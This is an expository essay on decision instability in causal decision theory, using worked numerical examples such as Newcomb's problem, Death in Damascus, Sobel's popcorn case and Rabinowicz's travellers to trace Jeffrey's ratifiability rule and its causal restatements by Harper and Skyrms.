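# Ratifiability and the instability of causal decision theory for an agent who predicts its own choice

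## How an agent's expectations about its own choice enter the calculation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Causal decision theory ranks options by their expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential decision theory.

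Philosophers have known since the 1970s about a difficulty for causal decision theory that they call decision instability. An agent weighing two options usually has some idea of which one it will take. In some situations that idea is evidence about the circumstances that make one option better than the other, so the ranking of the options can shift while the agent is still deciding. Richard Jeffrey proposed that a choice should be ratifiable, meaning that it should still look best once the agent has made it. Others have modelled deliberation as a repeated calculation that may or may not converge.

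### Options, states and two kinds of expected utility

The agent will perform exactly one of several options. It is unsure which of several possible states the world is in. Its choice cannot influence the state, but the state and the choice together determine the outcome. Each state has a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is that the state obtains, and these probabilities add up to 1. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the states' probabilities. For example, an option that yields a utility of 1 in a state with probability 0.7, and 0 in every other state, has an expected utility of 0.7.

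An agent can easily break the condition that the choice cannot influence the states. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as states when studying affects which of them happens. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for the case. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without, and the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Weighting each value by its probability given the act yields 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

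That repair uses conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S|A), is how confident the agent would be in S on learning that it was doing A. Averaging with these weights gives the evidential expected utility of an option:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and Σ is an instruction to add up over all the states.

Conditional probabilities record evidence, however, and evidence is not the same as influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theorists want an option to get credit only for what it would bring about. They therefore hold on to the requirement that the choice cannot influence the states, and weight the states by the agent's current, unconditional probabilities:

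U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Causal expected utility is calculated over states that the agent's choice does not affect. For a student deciding whether to study, "I would pass if I studied and fail if I did not" can be a state, because studying has no effect on whether that conditional is true of her. "I will pass" cannot be one, since whether she passes can depend on whether she studies.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the contrast in 1978, using V for the value of an act as news and U for its efficacy in getting the agent what it wants. They calculated U from the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I did A, S would obtain". The simpler formula above, which moves the causal facts into the states, follows versions that Brian Skyrms and David Lewis published in the early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the versions as equivalent wherever their background assumptions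 hold, as they do in the cases discussed here.

### Newcomb's problem

V and U agree in most ordinary decisions. The standard case in which they differ is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing £1,000 and an opaque box containing either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

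| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Suppose that the agent's utility is proportional to the money and that it is 95% confident the forecast is correct, whichever option it takes. Then V(one box) is 0.95 × 1,000,000, or 950,000, while V(both boxes) is 0.05 × 1,001,000 plus 0.95 × 1,000, or 51,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. The causal calculation can treat the two possible forecasts as states, because the forecast has already been made and the choice cannot alter it. Taking both boxes yields £1,000 more than taking one in each state. It therefore dominates taking one box, and U(both boxes) is larger than U(one box) whatever probabilities the agent gives the states.

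People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with a million. People who favour taking both argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would recommend taking both, whether it was full or empty. They add that one-boxers, roughly like business-class passengers, are rich because of what they had before they chose. Philosophers have reached no consensus after more than fifty years. The instability problem arises for causal decision theory, so what follows takes U as the quantity to maximise.

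### Death in Damascus

The same 1978 paper by Gibbard and Harper contains the example that has shaped the discussion of instability ever since. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers, and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides through the night to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. The man says he had expected Death to look for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there yesterday because he knew their appointment today was in Aleppo.

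Gibbard and Harper took the plot from literature. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, finds it in Somerset Maugham's 1933 play *Sheppey* and in versions going back to the ninth century or earlier. Gibbard and Harper added that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book correctly lists the city he will be in at the appointed time. The man knows all of this before he decides whether to travel.

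The book's two possible entries are states in the required sense, since nothing the man does now can change what the book lists. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0.

| | Book lists Aleppo | Book lists Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 0 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so dominance doesn't settle the choice. Gibbard and Harper gave no figure for "highly reliable", but suppose the book is right 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses. His probability that it lists Aleppo is then 0.9 given that he goes to Aleppo and 0.1 given that he stays in Damascus.

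To calculate U he needs an unconditional probability for each entry, and this is where his expectations about himself come in. Let p be his act probability for Aleppo, that is, his own probability that he will go there. The book can list Aleppo in two ways: he goes and the prediction is right, or he stays and it is wrong. So

P(book lists Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Staying in Damascus saves him exactly when the book lists Aleppo, and going to Aleppo saves him exactly when it does not. Hence

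U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

| Probability of going to Aleppo, p | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Aleppo |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Damascus |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Damascus |

If the man thinks he will probably stay at home, he should travel, and vice versa. The entry in the book is the same in every row of the table. Only his opinion about it changes, because his own likely movements are his best evidence of what the predictor foresaw. The two options tie at p = 0.5 because the example is symmetric, but the reversal would also occur without that symmetry. If the ride lowered his utility by 0.1, U(Aleppo) would be 0.8 − 0.8p and the options would tie at p = 0.4375, with Aleppo still ahead below that point and Damascus above it.

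By contrast, the evidential expected utilities V(Aleppo) and V(Damascus) are both 0.1 whatever p is, because the probability that Death is waiting in a city, conditional on the agent's going there, is 0.9. Evidential decision theory therefore treats the cities as tied.

### The identity behind the reversal

The dependence on p is an instance of a general fact about U. Stating it takes one more definition. The conditional causal expected utility of B given A, written U(B|A), is the causal expected utility that B would have if the agent learned that it was choosing A:

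U(B|A) = Σ P(S|A) × u(B, S)

To calculate U(B|A), the agent weights the outcomes of doing B by the probabilities that come from supposing A. In the Damascus case, U(Aleppo|Aleppo) is 0.1 and U(Damascus|Aleppo) is 0.9, because on learning that he was bound for Aleppo, the man would think his chances much better in Damascus. Likewise, U(Damascus|Damascus) is 0.1 and U(Aleppo|Damascus) is 0.9. When A and B are the same option, the formula becomes the one for evidential expected utility, so U(A|A) = V(A).

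Now, the agent will perform exactly one of its options. Its probability for any state must therefore be the average of what that probability would be given each option, weighted by how likely it thinks each option is:

P(S) = Σ P(B) × P(S|B), adding over all the options B

Put this into the definition of U(A), and then group the terms by option instead of by state:

U(A) = Σ over states of [Σ over options of P(B) × P(S|B)] × u(A, S)

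= Σ over options of P(B) × [Σ over states of P(S|B) × u(A, S)]

The second bracket is U(A|B) by definition. So

**U(A) = Σ P(B) × U(A|B)**

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow derives the same identity from the law of iterated expectations, the rule that an expectation is the average of the conditional expectations. For Aleppo, this average is p × 0.1 + (1 − p) × 0.9, which again equals 0.9 − 0.8p.

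The definition of U(A) contains no act probabilities, and an agent could in principle have opinions about the states without having any about its own acts. But once it has probabilities for its acts and for each state given each act, these determine its probabilities for the states. The identity holds at any single moment. Using it to track U as p changes, as the table above does, requires assuming that the probability of each state given each act stays the same while the act probabilities change. If the man heard on the way that Death had recently missed several appointments, the 90% would change too, and the formulas in p would need new coefficients.

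Options the agent will probably not take therefore still affect the comparison, as long as their probability is above zero. At p = 0.9, U(Aleppo) is 0.18, and half of that comes from the one-in-ten possibility that the man stays in Damascus.

The effect can be odder with three options. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent must take exactly one of three boxes. One is transparent and holds £100. The other two are red and green, and their contents depend on what a demon has predicted.

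| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Suppose for simplicity that the demon is never wrong, and that the agent is 96% sure it will take the transparent box. The best option then depends on how the agent divides the remaining 4% between red and green. If it gives them 2% each, the expected utilities of red, green and transparent are 100.2, 100.0 and 100, so red is best. With 3% on red and 1% on green, they are 100.5, 100.6 and 100, so green is best. With 1% on red and 3% on green, they are 99.9, 99.4 and 100, so transparent is best. The 96% does not affect the ranking because all three boxes hold the same sum if the demon predicted transparent. The winning margins are only 0.1 or 0.2, but a rule of maximising U selects the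 top option however narrow the margin. In a problem where the likeliest option did separate the alternatives by a large amount, small probabilities elsewhere would seldom change the ranking.

### Dependence on act probabilities, and a reason to change them

The recommendation for the man in Damascus depends on the probabilities he assigns to his own acts. This claim is easy to confuse with a second one, that calculating the recommendation gives him a reason to change those probabilities.

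The recommendation depends on p algebraically, even if the man never works it out. The calculation gives him a reason to revise p only if he also believes that its result bears on what he will do. Suppose he starts at p = 0.3, finds Aleppo ahead by 0.66 to 0.34, and believes he acts on such findings. The finding is then evidence that he will go to Aleppo. If it raises p to 0.6, Aleppo falls to 0.42 and Damascus rises to 0.58, and now he has evidence that he will stay. Armendt describes the man's deliberation as following this sequence, with each anticipated choice making the other city look better. Another man might know from long experience that his calculations never affect what he does, and that on mornings like this he travels about three times in ten. He also gets 0.66 for Aleppo. His recommendation still depends on his act probabilities, but calculating it tells him nothing new about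 what he will do, so he has no reason to revise p.

A revision can also favor the option that prompted it. In a variant of the case, Death is replaced by a physician who carries the only cure and who has gone, with the same 90% accuracy, to the city where she predicted the man would be. Now U(Aleppo) is 0.1 + 0.8p and U(Damascus) is 0.9 − 0.8p. The recommendation still varies with p, favoring Damascus at 0.3 and Aleppo at 0.9. But a man who starts at 0.3 and learns that Damascus is better becomes more confident that he will stay there, which makes Damascus better still. Gallow calls a choice self-reinforcing if the agent knows that whichever option it takes will turn out better than the other would have, and self-frustrating if it knows that whichever it takes will turn out worse. Because the predictions are only 90% accurate, the physician case approximates a self-reinforcing choice and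 the Death case a self-frustrating one.

A choice can be self-frustrating without a predictor. In one of Gallow's cases, a time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. The traveller knows from historical records that it burned and that one of two Roman generals had orders to start the fire, but not which one. If the traveller stops the general on the left, the orders must have gone to the general on the right, because the library still burned.

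### Why Newcomb's problem hides both

Newcomb's problem also has a predictor whose forecast tracks the choice, and act probabilities enter its calculation in just the same way. With the 95% predictor, U(one box|one box) is 950,000 and U(both boxes|one box) is 951,000; given that the agent takes both, the figures are 50,000 and 51,000. If q is the agent's probability of taking one box, the identity gives

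U(one box) = 50,000 + 900,000q

U(both boxes) = 51,000 + 900,000q

Both quantities change by 900,000 as q goes from 0 to 1, far more than the £1,000 at stake in the choice, but the gap between them stays the same. Gallow's figures for a predictor who is right 80% of the time also show a gap of 1,000 whichever act one supposes. More generally, if A has a better outcome than B in every state, then A has the higher average under any probabilities for the states, including those that come from supposing a particular act. So U(A|C) exceeds U(B|C) for every option C, and by the identity, U(A) exceeds U(B) whatever the act probabilities. Two options can change places only if their order depends on which act one supposes. This happens in Damascus, where Aleppo trails by 0.8 if the man supposes that he will go there and leads by 0.8 if he supposes that he will stay.

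Calculation also gives the agent a reason to revise its act probabilities in Newcomb's problem. At q = 0.5, the agent calculates an expected value of 501,000 for taking both boxes and 500,000 for taking only the opaque box. If it expects to act on this result, it should lower q. At q = 0.01, the values are 60,000 for both boxes and 59,000 for the opaque box alone. As Armendt notes, deliberation here leads straight to high confidence that one will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty. The agent comes to expect far less money, but it never has grounds to reconsider which option is better.

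## Jeffrey's proposal that a choice must survive being made, 1981 to 2004

Richard Jeffrey came to agree with causal decision theorists that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, but he did not want to use U to reach that conclusion. To calculate U, an agent must first determine what its choice can and cannot influence, and Jeffrey had designed his own theory to avoid this step.

That theory, which appeared in 1965 in the first edition of *The Logic of Decision*, ranks options by V. It treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and V(A) is the same however one divides up the possibilities. The student deciding whether to study can therefore use "I pass" and "I fail" as her states. According to James Joyce's encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey saw the absence of causal notions as one of the theory's main virtues.

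In 1965 Jeffrey also seems to have assumed that if an agent is sure an act cannot influence a state, it will not treat the act as evidence about that state. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, attributes this assumption to him and notes that he later gave it up. Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to it. Jeffrey therefore needed a way to stop an act's value as a mere symptom from influencing the choice, without appealing to causes. He proposed one in "The Logic of Decision Defended" (1981) and again in the book's second edition (1983). The proposal owed much to Ellery Eells, who was defending evidential decision theory on related grounds.

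### Deciding and doing

Jeffrey observed that a decision is usually as good a sign of the state as the act that follows it. Someone who has firmly decided to take one box already has whatever evidence taking it would provide. So if the agent supposes that it has made a particular decision and then compares the acts, they should no longer differ as evidence about the state.

Let dA be the proposition that the agent's final decision is to do A. The value of performing B, given that decision, is

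V(B|dA) = Σ P(S|B and dA) × u(B, S)

An act A is ratifiable if V(A|dA) is at least as great as V(B|dA) for every alternative B, where dA is the decision to do A. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's "romantic" version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

The formula evaluates doing B on the supposition that the agent has decided on A. If the agent were certain to do whatever it decided, "B and dA" would have probability zero, and the conditional probability would be undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Jeffrey therefore needed some chance, however small, that the agent would not do what it had decided. He suggested that death, a stroke, or a secret dose of sodium pentothal could intervene, the last being a supposed truth drug that makes a prisoner confess after he has decided to keep quiet. A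 change of mind would not count, because a decision that the agent later revises was not its final decision.

Rabinowicz doubted that such accidents could always give every alternative a positive probability conditional on each decision, as the definition requires. He asked whether he could really make a final decision to stay at home and then go to the cinema instead, without having changed his mind.

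### Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way the agent decides, and that slips between decision and act are unrelated to the forecast. The probability of the million is then 0.9 if the agent's final decision is to take one box and 0.1 if it is to take both, whatever the agent then does.

| | Given a final decision for one box | Given a final decision for both boxes |
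|---|---|---|
| Value of taking one box | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of taking both boxes | 901,000 | 101,000 |

Whether an agent has decided on one box or both, it would do better to take both than to take one, so only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

Ordinary evidential decision theory uses almost the same numbers, but it compares deciding on and taking one box, worth about 900,000, with deciding on and taking both, worth about 101,000. Jeffrey's test holds the decision fixed and compares the acts the agent might then perform, so the agent never counts the good news that a different decision would have brought.

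The man who meets Death in Damascus has no ratifiable option, because whichever city he decides on, the other then looks better. According to Rabinowicz, Jeffrey guessed that only an irrational agent, with something pathological in its beliefs or preferences, could lack a ratifiable option. Rabinowicz called this a puzzle, with good reason, because the man's beliefs about Death are well supported and his wish to live is hardly pathological. In the variant with a physician who has gone where she expects the man to be, both cities are ratifiable.

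Interpretations of Jeffrey's rule differ on what the agent should do when several options are ratifiable. Sobel and Rabinowicz read the rule as meaning that the ratifiable options are the ones worth choosing. Joyce describes two stages, in which the agent first eliminates the unratifiable options and then picks the remaining option with the highest expected utility.

### What the decision has to screen off

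The columns of the table give the intended result only because the probability of the million is the same in both cells of a column. In general terms, the argument needs

P(S|B and dA) = P(S|dA)

for every state S and every pair of options A and B. Once the agent knows what it has decided, learning what it actually does must tell it nothing more about the state. Philosophers say in this case that the decision screens off the act from the state.

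In Newcomb's problem this has to hold almost exactly. Suppose the agent decides to take both boxes but slips and takes only one. If that slip raised the probability of the million from 0.1 to 0.102, taking one box would be worth 102,000 against 101,000 for taking both, so taking both would no longer be ratifiable. This happens whenever the increase in probability exceeds 0.001, the ratio of the thousand in the transparent box to the million.

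### The prisoner and the clone

Bas van Fraassen found a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the decision does not screen off the act. Two prisoners must each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each serves four years, and if both keep silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so it is the dominant option.

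If the other prisoner is the agent's clone, who reasons the same way and reaches the same decision, V favors silence, because keeping silent is good evidence that the clone will too. Jeffrey thought this was bad advice, and his test supports confessing instead, provided that one prisoner's failure to carry out his decision is independent of the other's. Van Fraassen supposed that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other as well.

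Suppose that the two always decide alike and that each has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what he decided. In one version the slips are independent. In the other, if one prisoner slips, there is a 90% chance that the other does too. Counting each year in prison as −1 gives these values:

| | Independent slips | Correlated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to confess: confess | −3.96 | −4.00 |
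| Decided to confess: keep silent | −9.91 | −1.90 |
| Decided to keep silent: confess | −0.04 | −3.60 |
| Decided to keep silent: keep silent | −1.09 | −1.01 |

Only confessing is ratifiable if slips are independent, and only silence if they are correlated. In the correlated case, a prisoner who has decided to confess but finds himself silent has learned that something interfered, and that it probably interfered with the clone too. A one-in-a-million slip matters as much as a one-in-a-hundred slip, because the test depends on what a slip would indicate if it happened.

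Jeffrey accepted the counterexample. He printed it in the 1983 edition, called it the more plausible version of the story, and still held that the prisoner should confess. In the book's preface, he claims that ratifiability gives the right solution in many of the troublesome cases, "(alas! not all)". Sobel suspected that Jeffrey added those words at the last minute. By Rabinowicz's account, Jeffrey then restricted the rule to cases in which the decision screens off the act.

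Defenders of evidential decision theory could also reply that an agent should regard the direction of any slip as random, as Eells and Elliott Sober argued in 1986. If the prisoner thinks that outside forces will make his act match the clone's whatever he decides, he has no real decision to make, and decision theory cannot be blamed for advising him badly. Armendt (1988), who quotes them in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, answered that this is true only in an extreme case. The prisoner in the table carries out his decision 99% of the time, so he has good reason to deliberate, and the correlation between the rare slips still reverses the result.

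Sobel doubted the case for a different reason. It is hard to think of anything that would stop a prisoner from acting on his final decision without changing his mind, and that would probably affect the clone in the same way. A stroke could stop the prisoner, but that would not make it likely that the clone had one too. This makes van Fraassen's example strange, but a general rule of choice has to handle strange examples too, and Sobel agreed that the mere possibility of this one was enough to refute Jeffrey's rule.

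### Popcorn

Sobel offered a counterexample he considered more natural. A man at the cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if there is popcorn, and that he is so suggestible that he will go to the lobby if and only if it flashes. He thinks he probably won't go.

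Sobel gave only a rough ranking of the outcomes, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. The probability of popcorn is 0.95 given that he goes and 0.01 given that he stays, and he assigns probability 0.02 to going. His overall probability of popcorn is then about 0.03. U(go) is about −9.4 and U(stay) about −0.06, so under causal decision theory he should stay in his seat.

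If he decides to go, he will be confident that there is popcorn, and a stroke on the way to the lobby would not change that, so going is ratifiable. If he instead makes a final decision to stay but finds himself walking to the lobby anyway, the natural explanation is that the signal affected him, in which case there is popcorn and going is worth about 9. Staying is worth about 0, so it isn't ratifiable. Jeffrey's rule therefore requires him to go, even though he is 97% sure that there is no popcorn.

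Jeffrey could exclude this case too, because a decision to stay does not screen off the act of going. But that would not help him much. If accidental trips to the lobby had nothing to do with the signal, both options would be ratifiable, and a second stage that ranked them by V would still choose going, at 9 against almost 0. It would be better to question Sobel's verdict. Staying looks sensible because the man expects to stay. If his act probability for going rose above about 0.47, U would favor going too. Sobel relies on the man's present opinion about himself, and whether the man should rely on it is part of the dispute.

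Sobel thought Newcomb's problem had misled people because its right answer is a dominant option. A dominant option is best whatever the probabilities of the states, so Jeffrey's test will select it as long as the decision screens off the act. He believed that if philosophers had focused on problems without a dominant option, they would never have proposed Jeffrey's rule as a solution.

### Two travellers at a fork

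Rabinowicz criticized the rule even for the cases to which Jeffrey had limited it. In Rabinowicz's example, the decision screens off the act and exactly one option is ratifiable, but causal decision theory recommends a different one.

Two travellers, X and Y, want to meet but cannot communicate. Each can go left, straight on or right. They meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a heavy toll, and the left road is a little more comfortable than the right. The values for X are:

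| | Y goes left | Y goes straight on | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight on | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The travellers are psychologically very similar. They have been in this position before and have nearly always made the same choice as each other, usually left. So X thinks that Y will probably go left, and that Y will probably make the same decision as X, whatever it is. Rabinowicz required only that the first probability exceed 0.5 and the second 0.8, but the first must exceed 0.55 to guarantee his result. Suppose X now gives probability 0.7 to Y going left, 0.1 to straight on and 0.2 to right. Suppose also that, given any decision by X, the probability is 0.9 that Y decides the same and 0.05 for each of the other two directions.

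| | Before deciding | Decided on left | Decided on straight on | Decided on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Go straight on | −0.40 | −0.45 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Go right | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Before X decides, going right has the highest causal expected utility. Going straight on is the only ratifiable option, but judged by X's current beliefs, it is the worst of the three.

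Rabinowicz defended the causal verdict against two objections. One is that two travellers who follow it both go right and miss each other, whereas two who follow Jeffrey's rule would pay the toll and meet. Rabinowicz replied that Jeffrey's rule also leaves its followers worse off in the prisoner's dilemma, where both confess and serve four years instead of one, and that Jeffrey accepted that result.

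The other objection, which is closer to Jeffrey's motive, is that once X had decided to go right, X would have good grounds for thinking that Y was going right too, and would see the decision as a mistake. Rabinowicz replied that X now thinks Y is going left and knows that X's own choice cannot change this. X must therefore regard the later belief that Y is going right as justified but false, and has no reason to act on it.

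This reply depends on how X imagines the later belief. If X asks what would happen if X were to decide on right, Y's direction stays as it is, probably left, so the later belief is probably false. If X treats the decision as evidence, the probability that Y is going right is 0.9 and the later belief is probably true. A causal decision theorist will ask the first question, but Jeffrey need not. He could add that X expects Y to go left largely because X expects to go left. If X came to expect to follow the causal theorist's advice and go right, the advice would change to left. The advice is therefore unstable, but this doesn't show that paying the toll is wise. Rabinowicz said in 1985 that he had no conclusive argument for either rule, though he thought stability deserved some weight. In *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), he withdrew that view and argued that stability gives an agent no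 reason for or against an option.

### Jeffrey's change of mind

Jeffrey kept working on the problem for two decades after the second edition. He reformulated ratifiability in papers of 1988 and 1993, still assuming that Newcomb's problem was a real decision. In an undated draft chapter, *Decision*, he acknowledged that the 1983 criterion had "proved to break down in certain cases" and rejected that assumption.

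Part of the argument is that Newcomb problems often give the agent too much information. Suppose 90% of those who take both boxes had been forecast to do so, against 10% of those who take one. Suppose also that 90% of the people forecast to take both boxes do take both. Jeffrey showed that figures of these two kinds together fix the odds on the agent's own act:

P(both)/P(one) = (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1

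The agent must then be exactly 50% confident that it will take both boxes, and it cannot become more confident while deliberating without contradicting what it knows. An ordinary decision problem fixes only the probability of each state given each act, so the agent's probabilities for its acts can change. This objection does not apply to a version of Newcomb's problem that gives only the predictor's accuracy for each choice.

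Jeffrey's broader argument does apply to such versions. He proposed that seeing an act as promoting a result means keeping the probability of the result given the act constant while the probability of the act changes. He called this rigidity and thought it fails in Newcomb problems. His main example came from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose a smoker with the bad form of the gene has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, while the figures for the good form are 50% and 1%. A smoker who thinks there is a 30% chance that he has the bad form will put his chance of cancer at 9.3% if he continues and 2.5% if he quits.

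Jeffrey's results fit utilities of 100 for smoking without cancer, 95 for quitting without cancer, 1 for smoking with cancer and 0 for quitting with cancer. At first, quitting has the higher V, by 1.8. If the smoker became certain that he had the bad form of the gene, the probability of cancer would be 0.2 whatever he did, and smoking would be ahead by 4.2. If he became certain that he had the good form, smoking would be ahead by 4.96. So the probability of cancer given smoking changes as the smoker learns about his genes, and only the probabilities given the form of the gene stay fixed.

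Jeffrey concluded that this smoker is not deciding anything. The smoker's genes have already set the odds that he will continue at either nine to one or one to one, and he is trying to find out which. Jeffrey said much the same of prisoners who think alike. In *Subjective Probability*, published in 2004 after his death, he held that an agent who knows so much about how its acts correlate with the states cannot properly see its choices as causes of outcomes. On this view, the cases that had refuted his rule no longer counted as decisions, so a theory of decision did not need to get them right.

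### Whether the rule avoids causal notions

Joyce rejected that conclusion in 2007. He also thought Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability were not good reasons to abandon it. He objected instead that ratificationist reasoning, when valid, already presupposes causal decision theory.

Suppose the student has made a final decision to study. If she then falls ill and does not study, her chance of passing drops, so her decision does not screen off her act from the result. Nobody would want to remove this dependence from the calculation, because it is the reason for studying. In the clone case the prisoner's act also remains evidence after his decision, but there Jeffrey wanted to disregard it. The two cases have the same form, since in both P(S|B and dA) differs from P(S|dA). Telling them apart presupposes knowing that studying affects the exam result and that one prisoner's silence does not affect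 the other's.

When the states are beyond the agent's influence and the decision does screen off the act, Jeffrey's formula reduces to

V(B|dA) = Σ P(S|dA) × u(B, S)

This is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have after deciding on A. Skyrms (1990) reached a similar view in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, holding that Jeffrey's system had never precisely defined ratifiability and that a precise definition requires causal judgment to identify the states the agent cannot influence.

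Jeffrey's later work contains the best reply. Probabilities at a single moment may not distinguish the student from the prisoner, but the way those probabilities change might. If the student's chance of passing given that she studies stays constant as she becomes more inclined to study, while the prisoner's corresponding probability changes, then a theory can distinguish the two cases without mentioning causes. Jeffrey wrote that in the smoking case causal talk, "however useful as commentary, does no work".

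But an agent can apparently hold such a probability constant without believing in any influence. The man in Damascus assigns probability 0.9 to Death's book listing Aleppo if he goes there, and he can keep that figure while he wavers between the two cities, knowing that his ride cannot alter the book. If this state of mind is possible, constancy does not distinguish influence from evidence. Jeffrey found such constancy implausible in Newcomb problems. Causal decision theorists generally saw nothing wrong with it, and several adopted ratifiability with U in place of V.

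## Ratifiability restated in causal terms, 1984 to 1990

William Harper, Paul Weirich and Brian Skyrms kept Jeffrey's informal idea that an option should still look best once the agent has settled on it. Unlike Jeffrey, they had no objection to calculating U, so they replaced his formula. On the definition they share, an option A is ratifiable if

**U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A) for every alternative B**

As before, U(B|A) is the causal expected utility that B would have if the agent learned that it was choosing A. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gave an example in which two players choose at the same moment. The agent is certain that its opponent will make the best reply to whatever it does, which is left if the agent plays top and right if it plays bottom. The agent's payoffs are:

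| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Play top | 3 | 0 |
| Play bottom | 10 | 2 |

V is 3 for top and 2 for bottom. But if the agent supposes it will play top, it should expect left, and against left it would get 10 by playing bottom. If it supposes it will play bottom, it should expect right, and bottom is again better, by 2 to 0. So only bottom is ratifiable. The agent infers the opponent's move from its own choice, but holds that move fixed while it compares top with bottom. Harper thought strategic reasoning in games always combines these two steps.

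Jeffrey's formula used the probability of each state given that the agent decides on A but does B. The causal formula uses only P(S|A), so it does not matter what a slip between decision and act would indicate. In van Fraassen's case of the prisoner and his clone, confessing is the only ratifiable option whether or not the slips are correlated, because it is dominant. In Sobel's popcorn case, both options are ratifiable under the causal definition, whereas Jeffrey's rule required the man to go to the lobby. On the figures used earlier, going is worth 9 and staying −1.9 if he supposes that he will go, while staying is worth −0.02 and going −9.8 if he supposes that he will stay.

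Skyrms pointed out that the definition draws on two theories that are usually rivals. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) separates acts from states but gives probabilities only to the states, so it does not define P(S|A). Jeffrey's theory defines that probability but does not separate the states from everything else the agent has opinions about. Since U(A|A) equals V(A), the test is equivalent to V(A) ≥ U(B|A), which uses Jeffrey's quantity for the option being tested and Savage's, conditional on that option, for the alternatives.

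Once the agent is certain that it will do A, the identity U(B) = Σ P(C) × U(B|C) reduces to U(B) = U(B|A). If A is ratifiable, it therefore has the highest causal expected utility when the agent performs it, provided that the probabilities of the states given A have not changed since the agent applied the test. Skyrms proved that this still holds if those probabilities change, as long as they change continuously and A remains ratifiable over some final stretch of the deliberation. The result does not help an agent that has no ratifiable option, or one that must choose among several.

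### No ratifiable option

The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option on the causal definition either, because supposing that he will choose one city makes that city worth 0.1 to him and the other 0.9. Harper considered such cases pathological and had "no qualms" about a theory that makes no recommendation in them.

That is harder to accept when one option looks clearly safer. In the mid-1980s Reed Richter used asymmetric cases to argue that evidential decision theory is superior. In one that Harper discusses, an agent and a partner each choose between a cautious and a bold option, and the agent is almost certain that the partner will choose as it does. Neither can influence the other. Their payoffs are the same:

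| | Partner is cautious | Partner is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 10 | 100 |
| Be bold | 100 | −1,000 |

If the agent supposes that it will be cautious, its partner is probably cautious too, and being bold would bring 100 instead of 10. If it supposes that it will be bold, being cautious would bring 100 instead of −1,000. So neither option is ratifiable. Richter thought the agent should be cautious, since boldness almost certainly brings −1,000, and V gives that answer. U gives it only at some act probabilities. An agent that is 95% sure it will be cautious, and treats the match with its partner as perfect, calculates a U of 14.5 for caution and 45 for boldness.

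### Several ratifiable options

Skyrms's "Nice Demon" rewards the agent for choosing what the demon predicted, with 1 for the small prize and 2 for the large one. The agent gets nothing if the prediction is wrong. If the demon is never wrong, both choices are ratifiable. The agent is in effect playing a coordination game with the demon, in which each wants to match the other.

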